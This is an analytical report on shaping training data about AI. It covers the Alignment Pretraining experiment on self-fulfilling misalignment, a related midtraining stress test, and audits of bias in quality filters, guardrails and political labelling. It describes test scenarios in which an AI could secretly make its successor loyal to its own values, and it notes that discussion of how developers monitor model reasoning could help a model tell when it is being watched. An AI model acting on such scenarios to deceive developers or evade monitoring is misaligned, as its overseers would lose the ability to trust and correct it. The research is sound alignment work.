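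The developer would also have to reconsider the unit of text. Paragraphs worked well for Fast and Horvitz because a paragraph usually contains enough to tell whether it is about, say, military robots, but often not enough to tell whether the robots are real. A scorer who read only "The system had copied the file and told the testers that it had not" would need the title page or the surrounding chapter to know whether it came from a news article or a thriller.

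## Filtering AI discourse from training data: the Alignment Pretraining experiment

Grading how web pages portray AI is worth the trouble only if the portrayals affect the models trained on them. There is a simple reason to think they might. A language model learns to predict text, and its developer later instructs it to respond as an AI assistant. If the AI systems in its training data mostly deceive their makers and resist shutdown, the model may predict the same behavior from an AI assistant, and so produce it. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. (A misaligned model acts against the intentions of its developers or users.)

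In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (March 2025), Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that training a powerful model to predict a blog post about powerful models' bad goals makes it more likely to adopt those goals. He wanted researchers to build a dataset that measures the effect in existing models, then compare remedies on a small scale before a company tries them on a large one. In Transformer's article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he says the effect is still "pretty hypothetical".

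In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first controlled test, training models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. They wanted to change the alignment prior, which they define as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviors that a model draws on after pretraining when a prompt tells it to act as a particular character. Their proposed mechanism is that models apply statements from training in quite different contexts. For example, a model that has only read that a chatbot called Pia answers in German might start answering in German when a prompt calls it Pia.

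### A blocklist for AI discourse

One of the models needed a corpus with almost no AI discourse. Tice and colleagues didn't use a rubric to make it. Their filter is a blocklist of 685 terms in nine categories:

| Category | Terms | Examples | Removes a page by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer | Yes |
| Fictional AI villains | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet | Yes |
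| AI safety organizations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | Yes |
| AI companies | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot, autonomous system | Only with a term from the rows below |
| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates | Only with an entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, evil | Only with an entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | Only with an entity |
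| Existential-risk terms | 33 | extinction | Only with an entity |

For a document $d$, the rule is

$$F(d) = I(d) \lor \big(E(d) \land N(d)\big)$$

where $I$ means that the page contains a term from the first four rows, $E$ that it names an intelligent entity, and $N$ that it contains a term from the last four rows. The program ignores capital letters and searches the whole page, so the entity and the negative word can be anywhere in it.

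The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, or about 46.5 billion tokens, and 7.88% of the data for the next training stage. Tice and colleagues replaced the flagged pages with second copies of pages that had passed, which kept the corpus the same size.

I doubt that 9% of the web text was about AI, because some of the terms used to flag pages have other meanings. "Transformer" can mean the neural-network design behind most language models or a device on an electricity pole. One of the twenty most frequent triggers was "MI" together with "risk". MI presumably stands for machine intelligence, but doctors use it for a heart attack. Another was "agents" with "risk", which could match a page about chemical agents. According to Tice and colleagues, the flagged pages mainly cover science, software, biology and ecology, and military and government topics. I suspect that false alarms like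 these account for much of the biology.

Long documents are also more likely to match by accident. Suppose each 100-word passage has a 1% chance of naming an entity and a 10% chance of containing a negative word, all independently. Under the second rule, the filter would remove 0.8% of 300-word pages but 87% of 20,000-word transcripts.

Tice and colleagues print parts of three flagged documents. Two are about AI: a report on a public discussion of military AI ethics, and an article that praises AI for diagnosing cancer before listing kinds of AI that developers should avoid. The third is a podcast transcript in which the host advertises his networking course and a guest speculates that humans would always be at war with another intelligent, humanlike species. The caption describes this as a conflict between humans and AIs.

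The second rule only tests whether two words appear on the same page, so it can't distinguish good portrayals of AI from bad ones. It would match a story in which a loyal robot rescues a child from a dangerous river. Of the three invented documents used to illustrate the portrayal questions, the filter would surely remove the safety paper. It might miss the novel if the author always calls the AI "the ship's computer". It would keep the advertisement for an assistant that spends money without asking, as long as the text contained no negative word and no term from the first four rows.

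### What is known about the filter's errors

Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents by hand to measure recall. Of these, 230 were about misaligned AI or, more broadly, intelligent non-human entities in conflict with people. The researchers designed the blocklist to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data.

Even if the blocklist had caught 230 out of 230 in a fresh random sample, a miss rate of up to about 1.3% would still be plausible (roughly 3/230, at 95% confidence). This sample wasn't fresh, because the team used it as a target when designing the blocklist. It also came mainly from web pages containing science-fiction terms and from collections of writing on AI safety. A list of such terms easily catches pages that were found through them. A short story about a scheming machine with an unfamiliar name could be missing from the sample and also get past the filter.

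The appendix on the filter does not report precision. Tice and colleagues favored recall because, for their scientific question, leaving in a page about AI does more harm than removing a page about heart attacks. They say the blocklist is probably unsuitable for training a commercial model and suggest fine-tuned classifiers for future work.

### Four models and two sets of questions

All four models have 6.9 billion parameters. They trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text from DCLM, one of the two corpora in the SmolLM2 mix, and then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents in a stage called midtraining. Two of the models trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

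Alignment Pretraining tested the models on 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The Articles set contains 2,671 questions based on blogs, essays, podcasts and the scenario AI 2027, and the Textbook set contains 1,503 based on a textbook.

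Several language models then wrote nearly 15 million synthetic documents, including mock research papers, news reports and science fiction. For each Articles question, about 2,800 documents show an AI in a similar situation making the good choice, and about as many show it making the bad one. The models wrote none for the Textbook questions, so those questions test whether the effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

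The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The figures after post-training are for prompts that contained only instructions on how to answer.

| Training data | Articles, before | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
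| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Before post-training, removing AI discourse lowered the misaligned share by 14 points on the Articles set and 18 on the Textbook set. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it far more, while adding documents about misaligned AI raised it by only 6 points on the Articles set and not at all on the Textbook set.

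The 45% and 51% are both close to the 50% that a model would score by guessing. If a model guesses on a share $g$ of the questions and picks the misaligned action in a share $t$ of the rest, its measured rate is

$$m = \frac{g}{2} + (1-g)\,t$$

A rate of 45% could mean that the model understood every question and preferred the bad action in 45% of them, or that it guessed on 80% of them and chose the bad action in a quarter of the rest. Small models often can't do better than guess, and the unfiltered model was the most prone to choose an answer because of its position. The lower rates are easier to interpret because guessing alone can't produce a rate as low as 9%.

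The standard errors are only 1 or 2 points, but they come from asking the same questions in eight ways (four formats, each with the answers in both orders). They don't measure how much the rates would change if the team trained the same model again. The team could afford to train only one model per condition, at roughly $35,000 each, so the differences of a few points deserve little confidence.

The two question sets are also very alike, since the same model wrote both in the same format from the same kind of literature. The good answer is meant to be obvious. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The drop from 40% to 6% shows that the trained model learned more than the particular situations in its documents, but not that it would behave well in a long task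 with real tools, which a 6.9-billion-parameter model could hardly carry out anyway.

### Why more bad examples led to fewer bad choices

After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI did better than the unfiltered model on both sets. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. Maini and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why training only on safe pages backfired.

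But that can't be the whole story, because the result reversed when the team added the documents late. These are the rates on the Articles set:

| Documents added | When | Before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Misaligned AI | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned AI | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned AI | A final billion tokens | 73.5% | 45.7% |
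| Aligned AI | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned AI | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned AI | A final billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% |

The late additions used about a tenth as much synthetic text as the additions throughout pretraining, yet they had a larger effect before post-training. The 67.2% and 73.5% results are the paper's best evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment, because they are well above chance and both models remained worse than the unfiltered one after post-training. But the training of these two models was also the least like ordinary pretraining, since synthetic documents made up half of the text in the final billion tokens.

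The model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout became less misaligned early in midtraining, even though the share of those documents stayed the same. Nobody has a good explanation for this. Tice and colleagues looked for a mistake in their setup and found no obvious one.

The benefit of filtering shrank from 14 points before post-training to 4 points after it. With the prompt "You are an AI assistant", the gap was 10 points, because the prompt raised the unfiltered model's rate from 35% to 41% and left the filtered model's at 31%. The hypothesis predicts this, since of the two only the unfiltered model was trained on much text about how an AI behaves. But the model trained on the most text about misaligned AI stayed at 27% with the prompt, which counts against the hypothesis.

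Post-training can also produce low rates of misaligned actions without any special documents. OLMo 3, an open model of similar size, chose the misaligned action 15% of the time under the same instructions, compared with 13% for the model trained with aligned documents throughout. OLMo 3 differs from that model in many ways, including a stage of reinforcement learning that Tice and colleagues left out.

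Alignment Pretraining also tested whether further training would undo the effects. Training on multiple-choice questions and programming tasks changed the models' rates very little. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations made all four models broadly misaligned, and the aligned documents did not reliably protect against this.

### How little conflicting data it takes

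*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on larger models, with up to about 110 billion parameters. The team started from existing models and used an invented world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes, so the test isn't a replication. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another describes dispatchers who maximize profit. The team then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice.

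When the motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents, which totaled about 190 million tokens. The examples did not show which motive should take priority, so this preference came from the documents. But when the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13% despite the documents.

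The two versions of the model were nearly indistinguishable in conversation. Both could recite the charter, and they said about equally often that they preferred rules to profit. This is a problem for Tice and colleagues' results too, because answering a question with two written options is closer to a conversation than to a task. A model could pick the aligned answer and still act differently when assigning ships.

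### No natural page got a portrayal score

The blocklist removed AI discourse mostly by topic, so it removed favorable, neutral and hostile pages alike, along with whatever it caught by accident. The experiment therefore didn't test sorting web pages by how they portray AI, although it is sometimes taken to show that developers should do this. The 14-point drop could come from losing stories about evil machines, from losing the safety literature that the test questions were based on, or from some other change in 9% of the corpus.

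The synthetic documents do separate good portrayals of AI from bad ones, but each portrayal was chosen before the document was written, so no scorer had to decide whether a page was positive or negative. The documents are also unusually clear, since each one puts an AI in a high-stakes situation and explains its choice. But many of the good ones describe the AI considering the bad action and rejecting it, and a scorer could easily place these in the middle of a scale from negative to positive.

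Tice and colleagues tried 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a pleasant AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories would presumably get top scores on a rubric for favorable portrayals, but they were far less effective than the documents about hard choices. They averaged about 169,000 tokens each, so most of the text must have been about something other than AI. The documents about hard choices also resembled the test questions much more closely, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

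Testing a portrayal rubric would require scoring natural pages about AI, building corpora that contain equal amounts of AI discourse but differ in their scores, and training a model on each. A difference in behavior could then be attributed to the portrayal rather than the topic. No such test has turned up, nor has an independent replication of the original experiment or a 2026 classifier that grades AI portrayals in a real pretraining corpus. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) extends the method to compassion for animals and to AI identity, but it also uses synthetic documents.

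### Stories about the people who use AI

A rubric that scores only the AI's behavior would also miss part of what a model learns from a page. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, varied how documents describe the users of AI. They took 1,625 realistic tasks and had a model write four matched versions of each document. Users want to help others in the first version, exploit others in the second, pursue their own legitimate interests in the third, and just want to finish the task in the fourth. For instance, a policy brief on literature reviews describes researchers who share findings for the public benefit in the first version and researchers who mislead funders in the second.

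Copies of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on the four corpora played a trust game. The model gets $10 and can send some of it to another player, who receives three times the amount sent and may return part of it. When the other player had a record of ten exploitative exchanges, the model trained on exploitative users sent 8 cents to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. The model trained on helpful users sent about $4.30 to the person and $5.40 to the device. The distrust shown by the model trained on exploitative users was evidently aimed at people. That model also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others.

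The effect persisted when Kumar and colleagues regenerated the corpus to suppress descriptions of the AI's own behavior. Training on Tice and colleagues' documents about misaligned AI produced a different pattern of beliefs and behavior. So a page's portrayal of users seems to matter separately from its portrayal of the AI. A portrayal rubric probably needs a question about each.

A gloomier tone is unlikely to explain the effect of the documents about exploitation. The four corpora match in task, setting and genre, though a report about swindlers presumably sounds darker than one about volunteers. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the model's internal representations of emotion and found that most of the difference in beliefs and trust remained. Corpora matched for tone would test this more directly. The experiment also used fine-tuning, so a few usage reports in an enormous pretraining corpus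 may not have the same effect.

### Whether to filter

The case for changing the text about AI in training data has two parts: removing hostile portrayals, which the 14-point drop seems to support, and adding better ones. Adding text is cheap. Tice and colleagues generated about a billion tokens for $500, and developers can add the text near the end of pretraining without starting over. But in their experiment, the average score on seven general benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 points.

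Anthropic has adopted the second part. Its *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reports that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs improved behavior on tests very different from the training material. Fiction helped more than it did for Tice and colleagues, perhaps because Claude is far larger than their model or because the stories were more relevant.

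An Ars Technica report, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, quotes Anthropic as saying that earlier misbehavior came primarily from internet text that portrays AI as evil. The success of the remedy is weak evidence for that diagnosis, because good stories could improve a model's behavior whatever the original cause.

The main objection to filtering is that it leaves a model ignorant of AI risk. Such a model would be less useful for research on keeping AI under control, and it would give worse advice to politicians or worried members of the public who asked about the dangers. The filtered model averaged only a point below the unfiltered model on the seven benchmarks, but none of them tests knowledge of AI risk.

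The team replies that it doesn't expect to recommend filtering, and it regards this loss of knowledge as perhaps the most important side effect. Its results also give developers little reason to filter. Among models trained with aligned documents throughout, filtering lowered the misaligned share on the Articles set from 9% to 4% before post-training. After post-training, the filtered model was slightly worse, at 16% compared with 13% for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues conclude that the gain doesn't justify the effort or the risk of losing useful data.

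Others doubt that natural AI discourse matters much. Readers have told the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, that such scenarios could bring about the misalignment they describe. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, accepts the basic idea but argues that the effect usually requires a prophecy that stands out strongly in the training data, with little or no later training against it. It cites as evidence an experiment in which every kind of post-training that addressed behavior sharply reduced the models' tendency to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored.

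The pretraining results fit this view fairly well. The strongest increases in misalignment came from concentrated documents late in training, and post-training removed much of the benefit of filtering out natural discourse. The 10-point gap under the "AI assistant" prompt is the main reason not to dismiss the effect of ordinary web text altogether.

Tice and colleagues also consider a middle course, in which a developer would add good examples, put existing discussions of misalignment in a more helpful context, and remove only the text most likely to do damage. One candidate for removal is detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which a model could use to work out when it is being observed. A blocklist that caught these pages would also delete most of the safety literature. A rubric might be able to pick them out, but it would need a label for what a model could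 do with the information, because a page can score high on that while portraying AI neutrally.

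## Whose language and politics the rubrics favour

Filters that target harm or low quality can also favor some people's language and opinions over others'. Developers sometimes deliberately write this preference into the rubric. It also arises by accident, when a scorer reacts to how a text is written or to the people it mentions.

### Early evidence

In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues reported that tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, were labelled offensive more often than other tweets in hate speech datasets. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues used a reconstruction of OpenAI's GPT-3 quality filter to score articles from high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate articles from wealthier, more educated and urban areas as high quality.

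In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) then examined ten filters that select pages for quality or for being in English, using 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. They took the owner's interests, occupation and location from that page and scored another page from the same site. One quality classifier was trained to give higher scores to text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users link to. Removing its lowest-scoring 10% of pages would remove 33% of home inspectors' pages, while keeping only its highest-scoring 10% would keep 38% of news correspondents' pages.

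Pages from less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower. One language filter removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, partly because many Asian pages mix English with another language. Pages by individuals generally did better than pages by organizations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organizations can afford editors. The expected link between a country's wealth and how its pages fared was not significant.

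The quality classifiers mostly seem to sort pages by topic, much as FineWeb-Edu's filter favors education and history. A home inspector's page is often an advertisement, so the developer may want to filter it out. Lucy and colleagues add that some authors would rather keep their writing out of training data.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters for pretraining data. Hatebase is a list of slurs, and Shutterstock, which the makers of C4 used, is a list of sexual words. Dolma's classifier detects general toxicity, and HateBERT was trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse.

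The audit also covers Meta's Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which are guardrails, or models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Of the seven systems audited, these three are the most like a scorer with a rubric, because they apply written lists of harm categories.

The team ran all seven on sentences from Common Crawl that mention a gender or a place of origin. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged, by the group mentioned:

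| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America | Western Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 15.1 |
| Shutterstock | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 | 46.4 |
| Dolma | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 | 29.0 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 | 6.5 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 | 26.9 |
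| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 | 37.9 |

The paper concludes that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalized groups. The table supports this for the three guardrails, but among the filters, only Shutterstock has clearly higher flagging rates for women, transgender people and Central Americans. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, and Central American mentions far less often than Western European ones.

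These rates cover sentences that mention a group, whoever wrote them. Sentences from a transgender woman's blog, a pornographic advertisement and a hostile rant could all count as transgender mentions, so the audit doesn't show how often the systems flag transgender people's own writing.

Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated the rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so the rates also don't mean that Shutterstock would remove 77% of everything on the web about transgender people. Each guardrail flagged only 1.5% to 4.2% of 257,210 other sentences from the same pages, which no filter had flagged.

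Selecting sentences this way can create a gap between groups or hide one. Suppose a crawl has 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and a list of sexual words flags 100 from each. A second filter flags another 100 sentences about the first group, but only another 20 about the second. The word list then accounts for 100 of the 200 flagged sentences about the first group (50%) and 100 of the 120 about the second (83%), although it flagged 1% of all the sentences about each group.

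However, the published rates don't quite fit this description of the sample. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%. Some of the rates may come from a different set of sentences, in which case the selection problem could be smaller.

The Central American figures also need a closer look. Shutterstock, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard all flagged more than 95% of these sentences, although Llama Guard usually agrees poorly with the other two. A batch of near-identical adult advertisements could produce that result, and the confidence intervals wouldn't show it because they treat every sentence as independent. Counting the websites the sentences came from would be a quick check.

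### When a difference is an error

A gap in flag rates between groups isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose 300 of 1,000 sentences about group A are advertisements that the scorer should flag under the rubric, compared with 100 of 1,000 about group B. A perfect scorer would flag sentences about group A three times as often.

To find errors, evaluators have to compare the groups' false-alarm rates, meaning the share of acceptable sentences that the scorer flags. If it flags 70 of the 700 acceptable sentences about group A and 18 of the 900 about group B, the rates are 10% and 2%, and the difference is evidence of bias. To calculate these rates, evaluators need a random sample of sentences for each group, including ones the scorer passed, labelled by people who know the dialect or community and haven't seen the scorer's answers. They also have to compare how often the scorer misses harms, since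 it can fail a group by ignoring abuse directed at it.

Stranisci and colleagues did collect human labels, but they reported them for the whole sample rather than for each group. Two linguistics students on an internship decided whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. These figures exaggerate how often the systems are wrong on ordinary text, because the team oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed.

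The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46. If they removed sentences at similar rates, there were about 46 sentences that both removed and about 75 that only one did. Both kept most of the text, but they often disagreed about what to remove.

Some of the students' disagreements with the guardrails concern values. All three guardrails flagged an advertisement for call girls, but the students marked it to stay because some sex workers might feel unrepresented without it. If a guardrail's rules cover advertisements for sex, it may have applied them correctly. Anyone who objects to the result then has to argue that the rules are wrong, which a false-alarm rate can't show.

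### Testing the wording, the scorer and the threshold

Bias can enter through the rubric's wording, the scorer's habits or the threshold, and a developer has to test these separately to know what to fix.

A rubric's wording can favor a group even if the scorer follows it exactly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that filters that use Wikipedia as their standard mainly preserve Standard American English in a neutral, semi-formal style. A rubric that rewards "correct, formal English" would probably do the same. Wording can also have a political slant. For example, the safety prompt gives a 4 to a wish to overthrow the government, regardless of which government it is.

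The developer can test the wording by changing one criterion, for example from "uses correct, formal English" to "is clear to its intended readers", and rescoring the same pages with the same scorer. If pages in African American English then move up but keep roughly the same order among themselves, the old criterion probably caused much of the gap.

The scorer's habits are the problem when the rubric doesn't mention dialect or politics but the scorer reacts to them anyway. Here the developer can keep the rubric fixed and score pairs of texts that differ only in the feature of interest. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two versions of text $i$ and $s$ is the score, the average gap is

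$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s(a_i) - s(b_i)\big)$$

Paired texts have the same content, so it is much easier to tell when a gap between their scores is an error. If nothing in a safety rubric justifies the gap, at least one of the scores must be wrong.

But good pairs are hard to make. "She be working late" in African American English means that she usually works late, so "She is working late" would be a bad translation. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) criticizes a paired dataset that earlier audits had used. Its crowd workers were told to change vocabulary and formality, so a lower score for the African American English version could reflect slang or informality instead of dialect.

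*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used machine translation, which failed in only 16 of 17,495 attempts. When the sentences were translated back and compared with the originals, most similarity scores were around 0.95 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match. This suggests that the translations kept the general meaning, but it doesn't directly check the tone of the intermediate Standard English version, which matters a lot for a rubric on offensiveness.

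*Artificial Impressions* (2025) instead used 200 real tweets in each of two varieties of English, so every text came from an actual speaker. Real tweets preserve the natural connections between dialect and topic, but those connections make it harder to attribute a gap to dialect. A developer should probably use translated pairs to isolate the effect of dialect and real tweets to check whether the gap also appears in ordinary writing.

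To test for political bias, one could take a notice for an abortion-rights march and write a matching one for an anti-abortion march, with equally angry slogans and the same request to stay peaceful. A safety scorer should give both the same score. Pairs of factual claims are less useful, since one side's claim may be false and deserve a lower score for accuracy. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a web-document rubric.

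The threshold can turn a small gap in scores into a large gap in what stays in the corpus. Suppose that two groups of pages have normally distributed quality scores with a standard deviation of 1, and that their averages are 2.0 and 1.8:

| Keep pages scoring at least | Group averaging 2.0 | Group averaging 1.8 | Second group's rate relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 42.1% | 84% |
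| 3 | 15.9% | 11.5% | 72% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 61% |

The right way to judge a gap of 0.2 between group averages is to calculate each group's retention rate and errors at every threshold under consideration. Categorical labels need the same test. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, which Stranisci and colleagues counted as unsafe. Counting it as safe could only lower the rates in the table, perhaps by different amounts for different groups.

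### Left, center and right

Political labels depend heavily on the threshold, even when annotators agree. *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) uses articles from AllSides, a website that collects coverage of the same story from left, center and right-leaning outlets. Each article is assigned its publisher's label.

Two trained annotators independently labelled 60 of these articles from snippets and agreed on 91.7% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.87). This agreement is very good, though the 60 articles were evenly split among the three labels and all came from political roundups. One annotator matched the publisher's label 90.0% of the time and the other 81.7%.

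The two annotators agreed with each other on 55 articles. One matched the publisher's label on 54 articles and the other on 49, so on six articles both annotators gave the same label that differed from the publisher's. The annotators may still have been right, because a right-leaning outlet can publish a neutral report.

Both annotators labelled more articles Center than were Center under the publishers' labels, and few disagreements were between Left and Right. Wang and colleagues conclude that people mostly differed over how much slant makes an article biased, not over the direction of the slant. A developer who removed all "biased" news would therefore lose more articles by using the publishers' labels than by using the annotators'.

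GPT-4o did much worse than the annotators. It matched the publisher's label for 62% of full articles in an older collection, but only 41% to 45% of snippets in the newer one, where guessing would get 33%. Expanding the short prompt with over a dozen signs of bias for each side, such as support for food stamps or gun rights, lowered the figure for full articles from 62% to 59%. Adding lists of outlets and their usual leanings to the short prompt instead raised it to 68%. Such lists help a model reproduce publishers' labels, but it may then judge the outlet's reputation instead of the article.

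Accuracy doesn't show whether a scorer's mistakes favour one side. In the part of the study with human participants, a third of the articles came from left-leaning outlets, but GPT labelled only 23% or 29% of the articles as Left, depending on the type of explanation. It labelled about a third as Right, which matches the share from right-leaning outlets. This could mean that the model more readily treats left-leaning reporting as neutral. But the gap could also be due to chance, since there were only 60 different articles, or the articles from left-leaning outlets may have been more neutral.

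### Why labels made after seeing a model's answer aren't independent

A developer could try to check a scorer's politics by showing reviewers its labels and asking whether they agree. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of review with 124 crowd workers, who each labelled three articles alone, then labelled them again after seeing GPT's labels and explanations.

Participants' agreement with GPT rose from 61% to 72%, while their agreement with the publishers' labels stayed at 47%. When GPT's label differed from the publisher's, the share of participants who matched the publisher fell from 26% to 18%. Participants' confidence rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the increase was almost exactly the same whether or not GPT's label matched the publisher's.

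Longer explanations were more persuasive. Participants changed 37 of 186 labels after a three-point explanation and 14 of 186 after a one-sentence explanation. GPT gave some articles different labels in the two conditions, but the gap remained when Wang and colleagues excluded those articles. The study had no group that reconsidered its labels without seeing GPT's answer, so rereading may account for some of the changes.

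If reviewers would agree with a scorer on a share $p$ of the texts, and adopt its label in a share $a$ of the remaining cases, the measured agreement is

$$p' = p + a(1-p)$$

Participants initially disagreed with GPT on 144 labels and changed 42 of them to match it, so $a$ is about 0.29. At that rate, a scorer with 50% agreement before the changes would have about 65% after them, without scoring any better.

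Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a larger effect, using a control group. Crowd workers assigned themes to 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York, with five people reading each excerpt. When workers had no assistance, their majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's suggestions by 40%. In the groups that saw the suggestions, the overlap was 81% to 87%, and the workers saved no time. GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

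GPT-4's suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the speakers. Unassisted workers found 4 excerpts in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, while workers who saw the suggestions found 19. A developer who used such labels to estimate how often a community makes a certain kind of argument would mostly be measuring GPT-4's judgment.

Adding reviewers doesn't solve this, because they all see the same suggestion and move in the same direction. This raises their agreement and makes the labels look more reliable. Using a second model doesn't fully solve it either. Llama's F1 was 0.44 against the unassisted human labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, which suggests that the two models share some labelling patterns that people don't.

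To keep labels independent, reviewers should answer before they see the scorer's answers. They can discuss the scorer's reasons afterward, but the developer should calculate error rates from the reviewers' first answers. Schroeder and colleagues tested crowd workers. Experts may be harder to sway, but that's worth testing before relying on it, particularly if they have to review text from a community they don't know well.

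### Who gets to choose the values

A developer might reply that every rubric favors something, and that it is entitled to choose its values if it does so openly. This is a good reply to complaints about wording. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, and critics can quote the passages they object to. A developer could likewise publish its document rubric and admit that it prefers peaceful political change or a formal style.

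Openness about a rubric's wording doesn't excuse a scorer that marks down African American English for no stated reason, though, and the developer may not know that it does. Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing word lists with data on how often each list flags text about different groups. For rubrics, the developer should also publish the threshold and, where it has independent labels, each group's false-alarm rate.

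A developer could also keep several rubrics side by side. If three communities each wrote a rubric and a page passed two of them, the developer could sample the page at two thirds of the full rate instead of deleting it. This would protect text that only one community values, but it would also give every community some power to reduce the others' text. Someone would still have to decide which communities get a rubric and how much each one counts.

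The public can also help write the criteria. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries what chatbots should do when users ask about contested subjects. Its rubrics score model responses, not web pages, but developers could adapt the method.

Participants ranked four responses to a prompt, rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add criteria of their own. After a language model helped to remove unusable entries, the full version had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. It keeps criteria that contradict each other. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another is to include relevant Islamic context.

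In the full version, a response's score is a weighted sum of the criteria it meets, as a share of the highest achievable total. The weight of a criterion is

$$w = \bar r\, n^{1/4}$$

where $\bar r$ is its average rating and $n$ is the number of people who rated it. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rate 6 on average gets a weight of 6 × 2 = 12. Only its author rates a written-in criterion, so one person who gives their own idea a 10 creates a weight of 10, almost as much as the other 16 people together. A different formula would give the same participants a different rubric.

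The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are meant to be compatible. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants. One prompt involves a parent who wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under one core criterion, the response should have a neutral tone and no personal opinions. Under another, it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would call that affirmation a moral opinion, while plenty of other people would call it basic respect, so anyone who calls the two criteria compatible is taking a side.

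The scores predict preferences to some extent. In a follow-up with 982 people and 140 of the prompts, participants preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The full and core versions did about equally well, so simplifying the rubric reduced accuracy only slightly on average. But an average can't show whether the simplification hurt people whose views had been in the minority.

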